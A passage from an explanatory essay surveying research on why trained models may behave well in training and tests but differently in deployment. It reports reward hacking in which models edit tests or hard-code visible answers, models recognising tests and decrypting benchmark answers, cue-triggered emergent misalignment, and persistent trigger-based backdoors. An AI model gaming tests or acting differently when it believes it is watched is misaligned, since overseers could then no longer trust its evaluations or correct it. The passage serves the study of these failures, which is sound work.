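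They also proved that if several policies tie for the highest reward, whichever started with more weight increases its lead. Suppose three policies start with weights of 50%, 25% and 25%, and that the first two always earn the reward while the third never does. When the third policy has fallen to about 7%, the first has 70% and the second 23%. If the first policy follows separate rules and the second has learned the general task, training has widened the first policy's lead even though both score the same. The general policy would benefit equally if it started ahead. The outcome therefore depends on which policy the model was more likely to follow before this training began, at least if the policies themselves stay fixed, which they don't in real training.

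### Six labels, and a year that never arrives

A second experiment used six labels and twenty policies, one for each way of choosing three labels out of six. Each policy answered under its three labels and refused under the others. The researchers trained the model on labels A, D and F, and only one policy answered under all three. The model came to follow that policy, with accuracy rising to roughly 60% under those labels and falling to zero under the other three.

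The third experiment concerned *online training*, a proposal to keep updating a deployed model on its most recent real tasks. The labels were now years, and each of three policies answered questions up to its own cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. At first, the model followed the 2024 policy 78% of the time. It followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time after training on questions from 2025, and the 2026 policy 96% of the time after training on questions from 2026. Each update fixed the latest failure, but accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero.

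In all of these experiments the researchers planted the behaviour and gave the model no policy that answered under every label, so reweighting the planted policies could never have produced good behaviour in 2027. The experiments prove that a model can succeed in training and fail completely elsewhere, but they can't show how often a general policy would lose to a conditional one if both were available. Barzdukas and colleagues present them as existence proofs and don't expect natural failures to look much like them.

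### What scoring by the minimum would change

None of these experiments used a worst-case objective, so we can only infer its effect. Suppose a policy gets 60% of questions right whenever it tries to answer.

| Policy | Accuracy under A | Accuracy under B | Minimum if training has only A | Minimum if training has both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 60% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Alice or Bob, by coin toss | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
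| Alice under A, Bob under B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Answers whatever the label | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If label B is missing from training, Alice ties with the policy that always answers, whether they are scored by the minimum across environments or by regret.

If label B appears in the training set, even rarely, Alice's minimum drops to zero, although the average might hardly change, as in the coin example.

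The last two policies still tie. One ignores the label, while the other uses it to choose which character to be. The second may well be easier to learn for a model that already contains Alice and Bob. If the model learns that policy, training doesn't determine what it does under a label C. Adding each new label to training after it causes a failure could go on as it did in the experiment with years.

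Designers can't collect next year's tasks yet, but they can put next year's date on tasks they already have. In the experiment, this would have reproduced the 2027 questions exactly. Real tasks from next year will also mention new events and software, so a model might still tell them from relabelled ones. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest a complementary step, removing clues about the date from prompts.

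### Splits that nobody planted

Similar splits can be a by-product of ordinary training choices. In *emergent misalignment*, a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, starts to behave badly on unrelated topics too. Mixing ordinary examples in with the bad ones seems to prevent this. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested that approach in *Conditional misalignment* by training GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations.

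Diluting the insecure code with other training data appeared to prevent misaligned answers on a standard set of open questions, but not when the prompt also asked for the answer to be formatted as Python text. Without that instruction, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When the same questions included the instruction, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code. Neither the questions nor the bad answers had anything to do with programming. The models had apparently learned to behave badly in settings that looked like the bad part of their training data.

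Training on harmless conversations *after* the insecure code worked much better. With 10,000 such conversations, GPT-4o's rate under the Python instruction fell to 0.41%, though this was still about ten times its rate without the instruction.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more realistic setting in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Their models had learned to exploit flaws in coding environments, and the bad behaviour had spread to other situations. According to Dubiński and colleagues, safety training on chat-like prompts then eliminated the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

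This is stronger evidence than the Alice and Bob case, because nobody taught the models to treat chats and agentic tasks differently. It also shows how a minimum can mislead, since a worst-case score over any number of chat prompts would have looked excellent. Including agentic tasks as a separate group would have exposed the problem, and training on the worst group would then have concentrated on it. That remedy works for a division as obvious as chats and agentic tasks, but Dubiński and colleagues think developers who don't know which training data were bad are unlikely to guess narrower cues such as Python formatting.

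*Inoculation prompting*, another remedy, can itself give the model a cue about which environment it is in. It adds an instruction during training that permits or explains the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to carry that behaviour into other settings. MacDiarmid and colleagues report that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude.

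Dubiński and colleagues found that an instruction used in training to prevent a behaviour could bring it back in testing. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned from examples to answer as Hitler when a question asked for a particular answer format. After ordinary training, it gave his name as its own in 31% of tests with that format. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" mostly prevented this, but the rate was close to 100% when the test included the same instruction. The rate was also substantial with an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters. The models apparently reacted more to the wording than to its meaning, which makes such cues hard to predict.

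These effects were weaker under conditions closer to Anthropic's. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the original instruction 21.6% of the time when it had learned from a different model's answers, and 11.6% when it had learned from its own. Including written reasoning in the training examples also helped in a test on another model. But most of this evidence comes from training models to imitate examples, and Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning.

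### One exploit that stayed put and one that spread

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) did use reinforcement learning. Its environment is a number puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it can edit both. Training rewards it for passing the test, but the researchers check the arithmetic separately, so they can count exactly how often a model passes by changing the test or the puzzle.

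In one set of runs, the training prompt told the model that the test had a loophole. Two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, learned to exploit it nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed that part of the prompt, the exploit almost disappeared. They conclude that the behaviour depended on the prompt and was not deeply internalized. Whether this counts as a success depends on the prompts people later use, because a model that behaves well only without a certain cue may stop being safe if that cue or something close to it appears.

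Runs without the hint ended very differently. The models first imitated about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, of which about 1.2% happened to be cheats, and then trained on the puzzle. The researchers then tested them on HumanEval, a standard benchmark of ordinary programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, 38% of Qwen2.5-7B's were cheats, up from 3% before any of this training, and 41% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's were, up from 4%. Qwen2.5-7B had cheated on the puzzle by overriding the test, but on HumanEval the models wrote code that returned the expected answers to the visible examples.

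So the exploit carried over beyond one environment. A plausible explanation is that models in the first set of runs tied the exploit to the hint, while models trained without the hint learned something more general about passing tests. This generalization can also help developers. When Khalifa and colleagues penalized cheating in the puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B also cheated less on HumanEval, at a rate of 15% instead of 38% with the largest penalty.

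### Whether models notice that they are in a test

The most important distinction for safety is between tests and real use, and current models often notice it. Developers now measure this and publish the results in *system cards*, the reports they release with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports that the model notices tests and reasons about grading at significant rates, and that it doesn't always put these thoughts into words.

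Anthropic also examined the internal state of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of a behavioural audit, and a judge scored how strongly the model internally represented the situation as a test. In 43% of transcripts, the score meant that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no information about how the choices changed, or by how much. A model that becomes more careful in a test would receive the same score as one that becomes more careless.

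The trend extends beyond one company. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. Models sometimes also identify the specific test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

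Recognising a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour, and the evidence is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used an environment with a tempting shortcut and added one line at the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covers a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

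If the result holds up, newer models' low cheating rates are harder to interpret. On the same author's benchmark of tempting shortcuts, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But Fable 5.2 seemed to overclaim and exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. Its improvement may therefore be largest in environments that look like tests of honesty. Keeping test scenarios private, as Gray Swan does, doesn't prevent a model from recognising their purpose.

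In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found instead that all six models they compared did worse in safety tests than in similar situations from real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Giving it a correct description of what the test measured substantially raised its success rate, and giving it a wrong description substantially lowered it.

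The two findings may be compatible. The line added in the Fable experiment named the benchmark's subject, agent behaviour, so it came closer to stating an objective than a bare notice of testing would have. On this reading, a model's guess about what a test rewards matters more than its knowledge that it is being tested. Tests could then make a model look better or worse than it is in real use, and it would be hard to know which without comparing its behaviour in both settings.

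### Whether separate rules become too costly

Defenders of varied training reply that separate rules are easy to learn for two labels, but much harder for thousands of environments that differ only gradually. A policy would then need many rules and have to work out which one applies, while a single general rule would do the same job.

Uncertainty about the environment does make conditional exploits less attractive. Suppose an exploit gains 1 point where it works and loses 9 where it fails. If the policy believes with probability $p$ that it is in an environment where the exploit works, using it pays only when

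$$p-9(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p>0.9.$$

If environments blend so smoothly that the policy is never 90% sure it is in one where the exploit works, training discourages the exploit everywhere. Worst-case training can raise this threshold to about 95% by doubling the weight of the environments where the exploit fails.

The number of rules should matter as well. In Elliott and colleagues' theory, an idealized learner choosing between two policies that both have zero regret prefers the simpler one. Suppose a general rule has a complexity of 20, and a separate rule for each environment adds 3. The separate rules are then simpler in total for up to six environments, and the general rule is simpler with seven or more.

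Several results are consistent with this. The CoinRun agents found coins in new places, the maze agents reached cheese outside the region used in training, and the penalty in Countdown-Code carried over to other programming problems. Barzdukas and colleagues also had trouble making their demonstrations more natural. They could replace the labels, the names or the refusals one at a time but struggled to combine these changes, and the version with two languages took several attempts. This difficulty is weak evidence that clean conditional policies don't form easily by themselves.

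None of this directly tests how much harder it becomes for a model to maintain separate rules as the number of environments grows. The twenty-policy experiment shows that a model with only a billion parameters can hold many conditional policies at once, but the six labels in that experiment were explicit and distinct.

The reply also leaves out a simpler kind of conditional policy. If a single distinction separates all the training environments from everything else, a policy doesn't need a separate rule for each environment. It could do the intended task whenever a situation looks like training or testing, and something else otherwise. In the example above, the total would be 20 for the general rule plus perhaps 3 for the distinction, however many environments there were. A learner that starts from nothing would still be more likely to learn the general rule alone. But a language model has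 already learned about dates, benchmarks and tests from its initial training on text, so the distinction may add almost nothing to the total.

Conditional behaviour can also be hard to remove. Dubiński and colleagues cite experiments by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained models to behave harmfully when a trigger was present and found that this behaviour could persist through further training, including adversarial training.

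Variation should therefore help most when it makes training harder to distinguish from use, for instance by mixing in tasks from real deployments. Adding a thousand recognisably artificial environments would make it impractical for a model to learn separate rules for each, but the model could still tell training from use as easily as before. To find out whether a model behaves differently in training and in use, developers need to measure its behaviour in both, and Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has started to track the difference directly.
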